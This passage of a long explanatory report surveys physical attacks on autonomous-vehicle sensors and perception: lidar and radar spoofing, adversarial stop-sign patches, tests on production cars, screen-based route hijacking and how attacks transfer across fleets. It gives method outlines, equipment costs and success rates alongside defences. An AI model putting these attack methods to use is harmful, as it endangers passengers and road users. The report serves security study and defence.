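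The same equipment also created false objects. At 60 km/h, it made a false wall of about 1,000 points appear 20 to 30 metres in front of the car, but only on an older Velodyne lidar with a fixed firing pattern.

A person drove the car in all these high-speed tests. Tests with driving software in control ran at only 5 and 15 km/h. The aiming system also assumed a straight, flat road and a lidar at a known height, and it could track only one lidar at a time. Before publishing, the researchers reported the problem to companies that use lidar in their cars. Nobody has publicly tested the attack on robotaxis such as Waymo's, which the researchers acknowledge may have countermeasures.

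### Can a car detect the attack?

A flood of pulses is easy to notice. Sato and colleagues argue that software could recognise it by the disorder it creates in the point cloud and then slow the car down. A follow-up article, *From Lab to Road* by Suzuki, Sato and colleagues (2025), covers both the attack and its detection.

Repairing the data is harder than detecting the attack. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) explains that software cannot distinguish false points from real ones if it examines only the finished point cloud. It may therefore detect that the cloud is corrupt but be unable to identify which points to keep. The paper proposes using the full record of how much light arrived at each moment. A lidar normally reduces this record to one or two distances per pulse, which discards information that might reveal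 the real echo.

Removing points quietly, as Cao and colleagues did, leaves no such disorder. They proposed two software checks to detect it. One looks for false shadows in the point cloud. It caught 91.2% of attacks but raised false alarms on 17.5% of normal readings, which would be far too many on a working car. The other uses the horizontal angles of the points, and it caught every attack with false alarms in only 0.02% of cases. If that rate applies to each scan, a lidar scanning ten times a second would still raise a false alarm about every eight minutes, so the car would need to get several alarms in a row before reacting.

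Stronger coding would stop more false echoes before they became points. *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques* (2020) describes an early proposal to modulate the laser light with the output of a cryptographic circuit. But using more pulses either adds laser power, which can harm people's eyes, or divides a fixed amount of power among them, which shortens the lidar's range.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (October 2026) describes a chip that varies the strength of the pulses as well as their timing, so that a false echo has to match both. The researchers' prototype had a range of up to 120 metres, and their method protected 73% of the point cloud under attack when they applied it to measured sensor data. That should leave enough points to detect a truck, but it may not leave enough to detect a child at 50 metres, depending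 on which 27% is lost.

Cars also use lidar to work out where they are. The software matches each scan to earlier ones to infer how far the car has moved, so false points that shift from scan to scan can make it infer the wrong movement. This attack was hard to carry out on city streets because they contain so many real surfaces to match. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) raised the success rate there by coordinating the shape and movement of the false points. They also showed that a car can detect the attack by checking its lidar position against its inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation and which the laser cannot affect.

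### Objects shaped to escape lidar detection

An attacker can also deceive lidar software with real echoes. A neural network has to recognise a car from its cloud of points, and an unusual shape can make it fail even if every point is accurate. Guesmi and Shafique (2024), in *Navigating Threats*, a survey of 19 physical attacks on lidar, write the altered cloud as points xᵢ + δᵢ, where δᵢ is the shift applied to point i. The attacker looks for shifts that minimise:

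L_adv + λ × L_per

The first term falls as the detector becomes less likely to report the object, and the second keeps the shifts small. With a physical object, the attacker can't choose each shift freely, because the points have to lie where laser beams would hit a solid surface. The optimisation therefore changes the object's shape, which determines where the points lie.

One such object, placed on a vehicle's roof, hid the whole vehicle from lidar detection with an 80% success rate, according to *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021). Cao and colleagues doubt how practical this is, since the object must be made with extreme accuracy. Kim and Kaur add that point clouds are generally less susceptible to adversarial changes than images.

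An object's material, like its shape, can deceive lidar. A surface that absorbs infrared light or lets it through returns no echo, and a shiny one can produce false readings. Random timing and pulse coding don't protect against these effects, because the returning light is the lidar's own. The defence has to come from the detection software or another sensor.

### False distance and speed in radar

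A radar works out distance from the difference, Δf, between the frequency of an echo and that of the outgoing wave. If the outgoing frequency rises at a steady rate, S, and the object is stationary, the distance is:

d = c × Δf / (2 × S)

An attacker who transmits a similar wave can choose the frequency difference, Δf. If the false signal halves Δf, an object at 40 metres appears to be at 20. The sensor measures speed by comparing successive sweeps, because the echo from a moving object shifts slightly within its wave cycle from one sweep to the next. An attacker can add a shift that imitates motion.

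A false car's distance and speed readings have to agree. If it appears one metre nearer every tenth of a second, its measured speed should be 10 metres per second, and tracking software might reject it if it isn't. Komissarov and Wool (2021), in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar*, built a system with a single rogue radar that falsifies both readings together, so that the false car moves as a real one could.

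Radar attacks can hide objects too. A radar picks out echoes that stand out from background noise, so an attacker can hide weaker echoes by raising the noise. *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) demonstrated this against automotive-grade radar and also created several false moving objects at chosen angles.

Early attacks required knowledge of the target radar. In *Who is in Control?* (2020), the attacker knows which type of radar the car uses and therefore the main features of its signal. MadRadar, which Hunt and co-workers presented in 2024, works without this knowledge. It picks up the signal of an unfamiliar radar, estimates how the radar operates in real time, and then transmits a matching false signal. According to *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), the system can add a false object, remove a real one, or make a real one appear to be somewhere else.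 Keeping a radar's settings secret therefore no longer offers much protection, and an attacker could in principle use the same equipment against cars from different manufacturers.

The same survey describes mmSpoof, an attack that alters and reflects the radar's own signal instead of generating a new one. Its developers tested it on commercial automotive radars in moving conditions, at distances over 100 metres. Attackers can also use passive objects, such as reflective surfaces or absorbent materials, to change the signal that returns to the radar.

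These are mostly component-level results, and Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing among the field's main gaps.

### Distance, aim and equipment

The attacks make very different demands on the person carrying them out.

| Attack | Distance tested | Aim | Equipment and knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed removal on an older lidar | Up to 10 m | Continuous, at the lidar itself | Laser, tracking mount, laboratory electronics; the lidar's firing pattern |
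| Flooding a lidar with random timing | Up to 110 m | Continuous and automatic | More powerful laser system; little knowledge of the model |
| Flooding a lidar with coded pulses | Up to 110 m, weaker at close range | Continuous and automatic | As above, plus a receiver and rough knowledge of the scan |
| Object shaped to escape lidar | On or near what it hides | None once in place | An accurately made object; usually access to a similar detector |
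| False radar signal | More than 100 m in one test | Towards the radar | Radio transmitter or active reflector; in some cases, no prior knowledge |

Money is probably not the main obstacle. The parts for the long-range lidar system cost about $2,300, and the laboratory instruments and laptop used to run it cost roughly another $11,400. The researchers think cheaper devices could replace the most expensive instrument.

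Skill and position limit these attacks more. The attacker has to install a laser within sight of the road and keep it aimed at a small moving target, and the beam affects only one car at a time. Radar attacks need less precise aim because radio beams spread more widely, but they still require powered equipment near the road. The shaped object is the hardest to design, but it works without power or an operator, and every passing car can encounter it.

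## Do these attacks change what a real car does?

These attacks can change what a real car does, but much less reliably than their success rates against detectors suggest. In 2019, Tencent used stickers to make a real Tesla drive onto the wrong side of the road. Most studies measure something other than a real car's behavior, such as the output of a detector, the path of a simulated car or the steering of a model car.

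A detector that misses a stop sign doesn't necessarily make the car run it. The detector gets many chances to spot the sign as the car approaches, other software keeps track of earlier detections, and a detailed map may include the sign. To cause a violation, the attack has to overcome all of these safeguards until the car is too close to stop.

### From missed frames to a missed sign

Suppose an attack makes a detector miss a stop sign in 70% of frames (an illustrative figure). If each frame were independent of the others, the chance of detecting the sign at least once in ten frames would be:

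1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 97%

So an attack that sounds strong would nearly always fail against a car that needs only one good look at the sign.

Many systems need more than one detection because their tracking software ignores anything that appears too briefly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) report in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* that Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, starts tracking an object after four detections in a row and forgets it after six misses in a row. If the detector finds the sign in 30% of frames, the chance of four consecutive detections within ten frames is about 4%. The attack therefore succeeds about 96% of the time against Apollo's design, compared with about 3% against a design that needs only one detection.

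However, real frames aren't independent. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 70 centimetres between frames if its camera takes 20 a second. Successive frames look almost the same, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next.

The success rate also changes with distance. When Wang, Luo and colleagues tested one earlier attack on the YOLOv5 detector, the detector missed the sign in every frame beyond 35 metres, in 52% of frames between 25 and 30 metres, and in fewer than 1% between 5 and 20 metres. The average was 41%, but the rate was far from that for most of the approach.

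Whether this matters depends on the braking distance. For a car travelling at speed v and slowing at a steady rate a, it is:

d = v² / (2a)

With hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, the braking distance d is about 15 metres at 30 mph (48 km/h) and about 20 metres at 35 mph (56 km/h). An attack that hides the sign at 40 metres but fails at 25 has no effect, because the car still has room to stop. Hiding the sign at five metres also has no effect if the car is already braking.

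### Stop signs in a simulator

Wang, Luo and colleagues used this reasoning to test five doctored stop signs based on three earlier attack methods. They printed the signs at full size, stood them at the roadside and filmed them with a phone from distances of 45 metres down to 4 metres. They measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance and fed those rates into a driving simulator. The simulated car used a tracker, Apollo's planner, and control software from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

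Averaged over all distances, the detectors missed the signs in 5% to 71% of frames. But the virtual car never ran a doctored sign at any speed where it could reliably stop for a normal one. One sign, for example, went undetected in 62% of frames between 20 and 25 metres but in only 10% between 15 and 20 metres. At 30 mph, that gave the tracker enough time to register the sign before the car had to brake.

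The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect. It comes from YOLOv2, an old detector that couldn't find even an unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, and every frame beyond that distance counted as a success for the attack. Scored the same way, a normal stop sign would have had a "success rate" of 66%.

The researchers then redesigned the patterns to work between where the detector first finds a normal sign and where the car must brake. They also accounted for how small the sign looks during most of the approach. Against YOLOv5, the average miss rate rose only from 41% to 62%, but at 35 mph the virtual car went from never running the sign to running it in all ten runs.

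The car ran the stop sign in eight out of ten runs at 30 mph but in only one at 25 mph, and that one required a further change to the pattern. A slower car can brake later, so the attack has to keep working at close range, where the sign is large and clear.

The original attacks failed partly because the car braked hard. If it slows at a gentler 3.4 metres per second squared, its braking distance from 35 mph rises from about 20 metres to 36. With this gentler braking, the original attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign in 20% of trials with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with settings from Autoware, another open-source driving system.

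Some earlier attacks were dangerous without any redesign. One was a T-shirt with a pattern meant to hide the wearer from detectors. In simulations based on real video, the original pattern led to a collision in 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned pattern raised this to 82%.

The simulation may understate the attacks' effect because it dropped detections at random within each five-metre band, as though the frames were independent. Real misses tend to come in clumps, which makes long runs of misses more likely, and Apollo's tracker discards a sign only after six misses in a row.

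### Tests on four production cars

Researchers can inspect the software in simulated cars, but carmakers keep their software secret. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested production cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, another study with the same lead author. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, the paper doesn't reveal which four were tested or which car produced which result.

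The researchers took three published methods for hiding signs and designed each pattern using two detectors of their own, so the attack had to transfer to the car's unknown software. They put the signs on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons and drove past at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car's display didn't show a stop sign before the car passed it, or a speed limit sign as the car passed it.

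Three methods and two design models gave six combinations for each function, and the team tested each combination three times.

| Car | Sign | Combinations that hid the sign | Remembers a sign that has disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1 | Stop | 0 of 6 | No |
| Car 2 | Stop | 2 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 2 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 3 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Car 4 | 25 mph limit | 0 of 6 | Yes |

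Two of the 30 combinations hid the stop sign from Car 2 in all three runs, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported against unfamiliar models.

Those earlier figures were a poor guide to which attack would work. One of the two successes used the sticker method of Eykholt and colleagues, which had a reported transfer rate of only 18.9%. The method with the best reported rate, 89.8%, failed on all four cars, although its inventors had shown it working on an unnamed commercial car.

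An attacker who doesn't know the target's software would therefore probably fail with any one pattern. But an attacker who tried several patterns on a car of the same model might find one that worked every time. No combination worked in one run and failed in another, which suggests that a pattern's success depends more on the car's software than on chance. With only three runs per combination, though, the tests could easily have missed a pattern that works one time in five.

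These tests measured what the dashboard displayed, not how the car drove. A driver who sees the stop sign will still stop, whatever the dashboard shows. The camera gets about six times as many frames of the sign at 5 mph as at 30 mph, which makes the sign harder to hide at the lower speed. The researchers estimate that their results could apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous because it counts every such car from five brands, though the researchers tested at most one model from each.

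The tests also did not involve robotaxis, whose software may have a detailed map to fall back on. The researchers had just put up the signs on a car-park roof, so no map could have contained them. On a public road, a car with an up-to-date map might stop at the junction even if its cameras missed the sign.

### Why hiding a sign is harder than faking one

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that memory might explain many of the failures. They showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot where it had been. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present every time. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for at most about three seconds after it disappears, but these cars appeared to store the sign's location until they had driven past it.

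With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because a single successful detection can undo it. An appearing attack has to work only once. The researchers divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j, the chances of fooling the car are:

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

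With five stretches and a 50% success rate in each, a hiding attack fools the car 3% of the time and an appearing attack 97% of the time. The frame-by-frame average would be 50% for both attacks.

The researchers applied these formulas to a 2019 attack method that can either hide a stop sign or fake one. Hiding a sign had looked about three times as effective as faking one when judged frame by frame on the model used to design the attack. With memory taken into account, effectiveness was 45% for hiding and 88% for faking. Against six models not used to design the attack, the figures were 12% and 64%. All four percentages were calculated from detector results, not measured in tests on cars.

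The real gap between hiding and appearing attacks is probably smaller than the formulas suggest. The formulas treat each stretch as independent, but the sticker and the software are the same in all of them, so a sticker that works at 25 metres is more likely to work at 20. As a result, a hiding attack is more likely to succeed in every stretch than the formulas suggest, and an appearing attack is less likely to succeed.

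Memory can't be the whole explanation either. Car 1 resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function without such memory, and the only car that the attacks fooled, Car 2, had it. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. Some attacks may have failed because their patterns didn't transfer to the cars' software.

Sign memory protects a car against hiding attacks, such as a doctored stop sign, but prolongs the effect of appearing attacks, such as a fake speed limit. This may help explain why Ma and colleagues' posters could make two production cars display false signs when most attempts to hide real ones failed.

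### Pushing a car off its path

Attacks on steering face a different obstacle, because the car can compare its heading with its planned route. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They used three open-source driving programs from CARLA's public competition, TCP, NEAT and Rails, and left their code unchanged. The attacker knew the internals of each program's neural network but not the rules and controllers around it.

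Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three programs. With TCP, the patch worked only after the researchers corrected for how the simulator changed the patch's colours. They also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so the result doesn't show that a printed version would work in changing daylight.

Patches designed to steer the car failed against TCP and NEAT, even though they fooled the programs' neural networks. On a straight road, for example, a patch made TCP's network aim left, towards the opposite lane, but the car kept going straight. When the network's path points too far from the next GPS waypoint on the route, both programs ignore the network and steer towards the waypoint.

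When the researchers switched off TCP's rules, the patches made the car leave its lane. The attack on NEAT failed even without the rules, probably because the controller that turns the planned path into steering commands smoothed out the error. The researchers calculated that the GPS rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. But a rule that corrects the steering doesn't protect against a false stop, because a stationary car hasn't left its route.

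Simpler systems lack these corrections. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) tested small robot cars that steer directly from a single camera at 1 to 2 metres per second. False lane lines projected onto the track shifted the steering by an average of 0.27 on the software's own scale. Changing the steering commands inside the software shifted it by 0.72, but the attacker must already have broken into the system to do this. The projection barely affected the computer's speed, so a monitor that checks only for an overloaded processor would miss it. The result confirms that a physical attack can change how a real vehicle steers, but the cars tested had almost nothing between the camera and the steering.

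*Beyond Crash* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to take over a car's whole route, and its attack got past the defences of a different version of TCP. The attacking vehicle drives about 12 metres in front of the victim and carries a screen on its back. Unlike a printed patch, the screen can adapt to how the victim responds. A rear-facing camera tracks the response, and software changes the pattern on the screen to correct the victim's course.

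In CARLA, the attack brought the victim car to within six metres of the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 routes with TCP, and on the same number with SimLingo, a model that combines vision, language and driving. The attack worked less often over longer distances. Across the two programs, it succeeded in 25 of 26 attempts on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three. The car mostly drove normally, so a passenger who didn't know the city might not notice.

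It isn't clear why TCP followed the screen after resisting the patches. The moving attacker may have turned the car gradually enough to avoid triggering the GPS rules, or this version may have had weaker rules. Unlike Wong and colleagues, Sun and colleagues didn't switch the rules on and off. They also report no success rate for a lead vehicle with a blank screen, so the victim's tendency to follow the vehicle in front may explain some of the effect.

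The physical test was much more limited, using an indoor model car running TCP and a phone as the attacking screen. The car was supposed to go straight, but a "left" pattern turned its wheels an average of 20.5 degrees left, and a "right" pattern turned them an average of 13.1 degrees right. This shows the screen can influence steering outside a simulator, but the model car had no junctions to cross or route to keep to.

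One attacking vehicle can mislead only the car behind it, and the attacker has to stay in front of that car through every junction. Route hijacking is therefore a greater danger to a particular passenger than to a fleet.

### Ordinary objects that stop a car

Making a car stop unnecessarily may not require an adversarial pattern. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that cause planning software to do this. These cases fall outside the usual definition of a physical adversarial attack because perception works correctly. For example, the car correctly detects and locates a cardboard box, but its planning software wrongly decides to stop.

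One flaw in Apollo comes from a safety margin. The planner adds 0.4 metres to the edge of each stationary object beside the lane, then checks whether the remaining gap is at least as wide as the car, which is 2.11 metres. Suppose a lane is 2.8 metres wide and a box stands just outside the line on each side. The two margins take up 0.8 metres and leave a gap of 2.0 metres, so the planner treats the lane as blocked, even though nothing is in it and the car would fit with 0.69 metres to spare.

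The researchers wrote a program to find such flaws automatically. It places objects around a simulated car and keeps adjusting them, looking for cases where the planner abandons a manoeuvre even though the objects don't block the road or give it any other good reason to do so.

The program found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could prevent it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Follow-up tests used simulation and sensor recordings from real vehicles. In these tests, boxes or parked bicycles entirely off the road left the car stuck on an empty street or at an empty junction. In another case, a car following behind made the planner give up a necessary lane change.

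Finding the flaws required access to the planners' code, but an attacker needs only a few everyday objects to exploit one. Unlike the hiding attacks, this approach takes advantage of the car's caution, so widening the safety margins to prevent collisions may make false stops more likely.

All nine flaws were in open-source research software, and nobody has shown that today's commercial robotaxis share them. Wan and colleagues do describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that weren't blocking its way. The car's screen showed its surroundings correctly, so they suspect the planner was at fault, although Waymo hadn't published a cause. The car called remote assistance twice, which made things worse, and Waymo eventually had to send people to the scene.

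## Why might one attack work on a whole fleet?

Cars in one fleet run the same perception model, so a pattern that fools one of them will probably fool others that meet it in similar conditions. If another company's cars run a different model, the pattern has to transfer, meaning it must also fool a model it wasn't designed for. This is more likely if the two companies trained their models on the same data. If both companies bought the same perception system from one supplier, the pattern doesn't need to transfer.

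### The same model in every car

Two cars whose networks have the same weights (the numbers set in training) would produce practically the same output for the same image. An attacker who has fooled one therefore doesn't need an attack that transfers between different networks to fool the other.

Wang and colleagues got all-or-nothing results on production cars, which fits this explanation. But they had only one car of each model, so nobody knows whether a second would have behaved the same way.

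Identical sensors can also share a weakness. Every Velodyne VLP-16 lidar fires in a fixed rhythm, so a laser system built to erase points from one could erase them from another.

In practice, two cars never receive exactly the same image. Chi and colleagues say that changes in light, viewing angle and background can stop a physical attack from working. The tarmac-style poster that created ghost vehicles worked less often in shade than in sunlight. Speed also matters, and the redesigned stop-sign patterns almost always failed against a slower car.

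Cars in a fleet may also differ in hardware and software. Tesla's older cars have a different computer from its newer ones, and Waymo took several weeks to roll out one of its 2026 fixes, so its cars ran different versions during that time.

An attack may still work after a software update, however. Sun and colleagues took screen patterns designed for one version of the driving program TCP and tried them on two others to simulate an update. One had different internal dimensions and output layers, and the other had also received further training. The patterns scored 100% on one measure of hijacking, and on a second they did about as well as when the attacker knew the model. All three versions used the same type of network to process images, though, and an update that replaced that network might have disrupted the attack more.

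### One pattern for many images

An attack on a fleet also has to work on many different views. The first adversarial examples were tailored to a single image, but Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single patterns that fool a classifier on most images. They looked for a pattern v that satisfies two conditions:

size of v ≤ ξ

P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

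Here k(x) is the label the classifier gives to image x, ξ is the largest change allowed, and δ is the share of images on which the pattern may fail. If δ is 0.2, the pattern must change the label of at least 80% of images.

The method goes through a set of sample images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to fool the classifier on an image, the method calculates the smallest extra change that would fool it, adds this change to the pattern, and scales the result back if it has become too large. It keeps going through the images until the pattern fools the classifier on enough of them.

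The researchers made each pattern from 10,000 sample images. The patterns changed each colour value by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is hard for a person to notice. On 50,000 other images, they changed the label 78% to 94% of the time, depending on the classifier. A pattern made from only 500 images changed one classifier's label on more than 30% of new images.

The weakness was difficult to remove. Processing the sample images in a different order produced a different pattern that also worked, so many patterns can work against the same classifier. After the researchers retrained one classifier on altered images, a new pattern designed against it still worked 76% of the time, down from 94% before retraining.

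These patterns covered the entire image, which a roadside attacker can't achieve without tampering with the camera. A poster or sticker fills only a small part of the view, but the principle still applies because an attacker can optimise a printed pattern over many scenes, angles and distances.

### Why a pattern transfers to another model

The patterns of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also fooled classifiers they weren't designed for, with success rates of 39% to 74%. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", had already reported that such examples can transfer between classifiers.

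One experiment separated the effect of a network's structure from that of its training data. Researchers split 60,000 images of handwritten digits into two halves, then trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. For each network, they altered test images just enough to fool it every time, then strengthened the changes and showed the images to the other two. The error rate was 96% to 98% if the network being tested had trained on the same half as the one the images were made to fool, even though the two differed in size, and 22% to 50% if it had trained on a different half. Random noise of the same strength caused errors less than 3% of the time.

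In this small experiment, sharing training data mattered more than sharing a network structure. The networks were tiny by current standards, and both halves of the data came from the same collection, so the result is only weak evidence about car companies that gather data in different cities with different cameras.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that training data contain patterns that help a network identify objects but are easy to disrupt, such as a faint texture common on stop signs. By this explanation, networks trained on similar data tend to learn the same patterns, so disrupting one pattern can fool all of the networks.

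In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) estimated that adversarial changes extend in about 25 independent directions and that two models share a significant fraction of these. They also constructed cases in which attacks don't transfer between models, so transfer isn't inevitable.

How a network is trained also seems to affect whether an attack transfers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained on labelled images with networks trained in other ways, such as contrastive learning, which teaches a network to recognise whether two images are versions of the same one. Attacks transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways. They should have transferred better if the fragile patterns were useful to every kind of network, as the 2019 explanation might suggest.

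An attack is more likely to work if the attacker designs it on a closer copy of the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes how to send chosen inputs to an unknown classifier, record its outputs and train a substitute on them. In the paper's tests, attacks designed on substitutes also worked on the originals, which were commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. This would be harder with a robotaxi, which doesn't return an output for each image. Someone who owns a car with a dashboard display could collect some outputs, but slowly.

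### Transfer between driving models

In recent tests on driving models, attacks designed for one model fooled others anywhere from almost never to about 74% of the time. Some of the highest rates come from sign classifiers. The 74% figure is from Ji and colleagues' digital tests of edge patterns. But patterns designed on three of their four classifiers did poorly against the fourth, which had a different structure.

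Attacks also transfer substantially between detectors. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports an average success rate of over 54%, by its own measure, on driving images and seven unfamiliar detectors. The patch that Zhu and colleagues designed on two detectors lowered the accuracy score of a third, SSD, to 32.1. Adding SSD to the design process lowered its score only slightly more, to 30.7, but a patch designed on SSD and one other detector lowered it to as little as 21.0. Knowing the target detector in advance could therefore make an attack much more effective.

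The full-size Audi camouflage gives the best physical evidence that an attack can transfer between models. The simulated transfer tests used only versions of the object detector BEVFormer, but the physical test also included two models from another family, BEVDet. Lyu and colleagues report that the camouflage removed 49.6% of detections on the model used to design it, 47% on a smaller BEVFormer, and 64% and 42% on the two BEVDet models. On average, it worked about as well on the other three models as on the one used to design it, although each figure comes from only 150 samples of a single car.

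*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tested three research models that process images and text together. In a simulator, the researchers put patches on a bus shelter to make the models recommend driving on towards a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Designing each patch took about 6,000 queries and no access to the models' internals. The patches succeeded 72% to 84% of the time on the model used to design them and 58% to 72% on the other two, though each pairing of patch and model had only five runs.

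Fernandez and colleagues attribute the transfer mainly to similar vision encoders, the components that convert an image into numbers for the rest of the model. Their results give this limited support. The patch transferred best from LeapVAD to OmniDrive, two models they classify as having different types of encoder, and it worked slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD.

Attacks on end-to-end driving models, by contrast, have transferred poorly from one model to another. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four planners that score a fixed list of possible paths and follow the one with the highest score. Small digital changes to the front camera's image, made with full access to the planner, always disrupted its choice, and collision rates reached 26% to 51%. But the attacks hardly transferred between planners of different designs and transferred only partly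 within one family. *UniAda* (2026) also found weak transfer, even between two closely related driving networks.

Planners can therefore share a weakness without being vulnerable to the same patch. Bouzidi and colleagues used the same attack method on all four planners, and designing a patch took 10 to 15 minutes on an ordinary graphics card. An attacker with access to several companies' models could quickly make a separate patch for each, but a single patch probably wouldn't work on all of them.

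Commercial cars have proved harder to fool than most research models. In Wang and colleagues' tests, attacks worked for only two of 30 combinations of car, sign and pattern.

### Shared data and suppliers

Attacks may transfer unusually well between research models because the models have much in common. Many detectors are trained on the same public datasets, such as nuScenes, which contains driving recordings from several cameras and other sensors. For their simulated tests, Lyu and colleagues also gave every model extra training on the same 500 samples. The models needed this training to work in the simulator, but it may have made their weaknesses more alike.

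The largest robotaxi companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Baidu, develop their own driving software and collect their own road data. They may still use similar network designs or start from the same publicly available models, but outsiders can't check how much similarity remains after years of private training. Published transfer rates therefore probably overestimate how often an attack that works on one company's cars would also work on another's.

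Ordinary car brands are more likely to share vulnerabilities because many buy driver-assistance technology from the same suppliers. Mobileye, for example, sells vision chips and software to many carmakers. If two brands use the same version of a supplier's vision model, an attack that works on one brand's cars could also work on the other's, even if the cars look different. Differences in cameras, mounting height and settings could still make the attack fail on one of them.

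### From one object to many failures

Suppose 200 cars from a fleet pass a doctored sign each day, and it makes 5% of them run a junction. Both numbers are illustrative. The expected number of failures is:

200 × 0.05 = 10 per day

The total grows by ten a day until someone removes the sign, reroutes the cars or changes the software. If the cars pass at even intervals over 24 hours and fail independently, there is about a 50% chance of at least one failure in the first 14 passes, or 100 minutes. The harm depends on traffic at the junction and on how long the operator takes to realize that the first few failures are connected.

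The same 5% could also come from failures clustered in time. If the attack works every time low sun hits the sign, and never otherwise, ten cars in a row might fail within 72 minutes, with none failing for the rest of the day. An operator would be more likely to notice such a cluster, but it could also put several cars in trouble at the same junction at once.

An attacker can cause more failures by putting up copies of a sign. If one sign causes 10 failures a day, 20 equally effective signs at equally busy junctions would cause 200, although each extra sign also gives the public another chance to spot the attack. Some patterns are harder to copy. Lyu and colleagues note that their camouflage depends on the vehicle's shape, so an attacker would have to repeat the optimisation for a different class of vehicle.

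An attack that uses an aimed device scales much less well. At the same junction, about eight of the fleet's cars would pass someone with a laser in an hour. Even with a 50% success rate, the laser would cause about four failures, and the operator would have to stay nearby. Attacking twice as many cars at once would take roughly twice as many devices.

Fernandez and colleagues consider an attacker who takes over a digital advertising display. If many displays shared one control system, an intruder could in principle show the same pattern on all of them at a chosen moment. Only cars within view of a display would be affected, but this is one of the few plausible ways for an image to cause simultaneous failures across a city.

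### How correlation changes the worst day

Suppose a fleet has N cars, and each has a probability p of failing on a given day. Let ρ be the correlation between any two cars' failures, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means they always fail together. The average number of failures is Np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how widely the daily number spreads around that average, is:

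Np(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance if the cars fail independently. The rest comes from correlation between pairs of cars. Each car can be paired with N − 1 others, so even a small correlation greatly increases the variance in a large fleet.

A fleet of 4,000 cars, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on a given day, averages four failures a day. These numbers and the correlations below are illustrative.

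| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation | If one car has failed, chance that another given car has too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 4.5 | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 12.8 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 40.0 | 10.1% |

A standard deviation of 40 around an average of four means that most days have few or no failures and a rare day has very many. For example, a hazard might arise on one day in 100 and give every car a 10% chance of failing. The fleet would then have about 400 failures on that day and none on the others, so ρ would be roughly 0.1.

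But another fleet could have the same average and almost the same ρ with a much higher peak. Three or four of its cars might fail independently on an ordinary day, while all 4,000 fail on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. A city that knew only ρ couldn't tell whether to prepare for 400 stranded cars or 4,000.

The formula also assumes the same correlation between every pair of cars, but cars share weather, a power supply and any doctored signs only with others in the same city. If the 4,000 cars were divided equally among ten cities, with a correlation of 0.1 within each city and none between cities, the standard deviation would fall from 40 to about 13. A faulty software update could still affect all ten cities at once.

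There appears to be no published measurement of ρ for a deployed fleet. Estimating it would require records of which cars met a hazard and when, including those that passed safely, but incident reports mainly cover the cars that failed. Attack studies don't provide an estimate either, because they usually test one car at a time. Shared software doesn't mean that ρ equals 1. All the Waymo cars recalled over flooded roads had the same defect, but a car could fail only if it reached a flood.

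### The software monoculture argument

Security researchers have worried about shared software for decades. In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Geer and co-workers argued that Microsoft's dominance in operating systems was a security risk, because one flaw could expose most of the world's computers to the same attack. They compared this to a monoculture in farming, where a disease that kills one plant can kill the whole crop, and they recommended more variety in operating systems.

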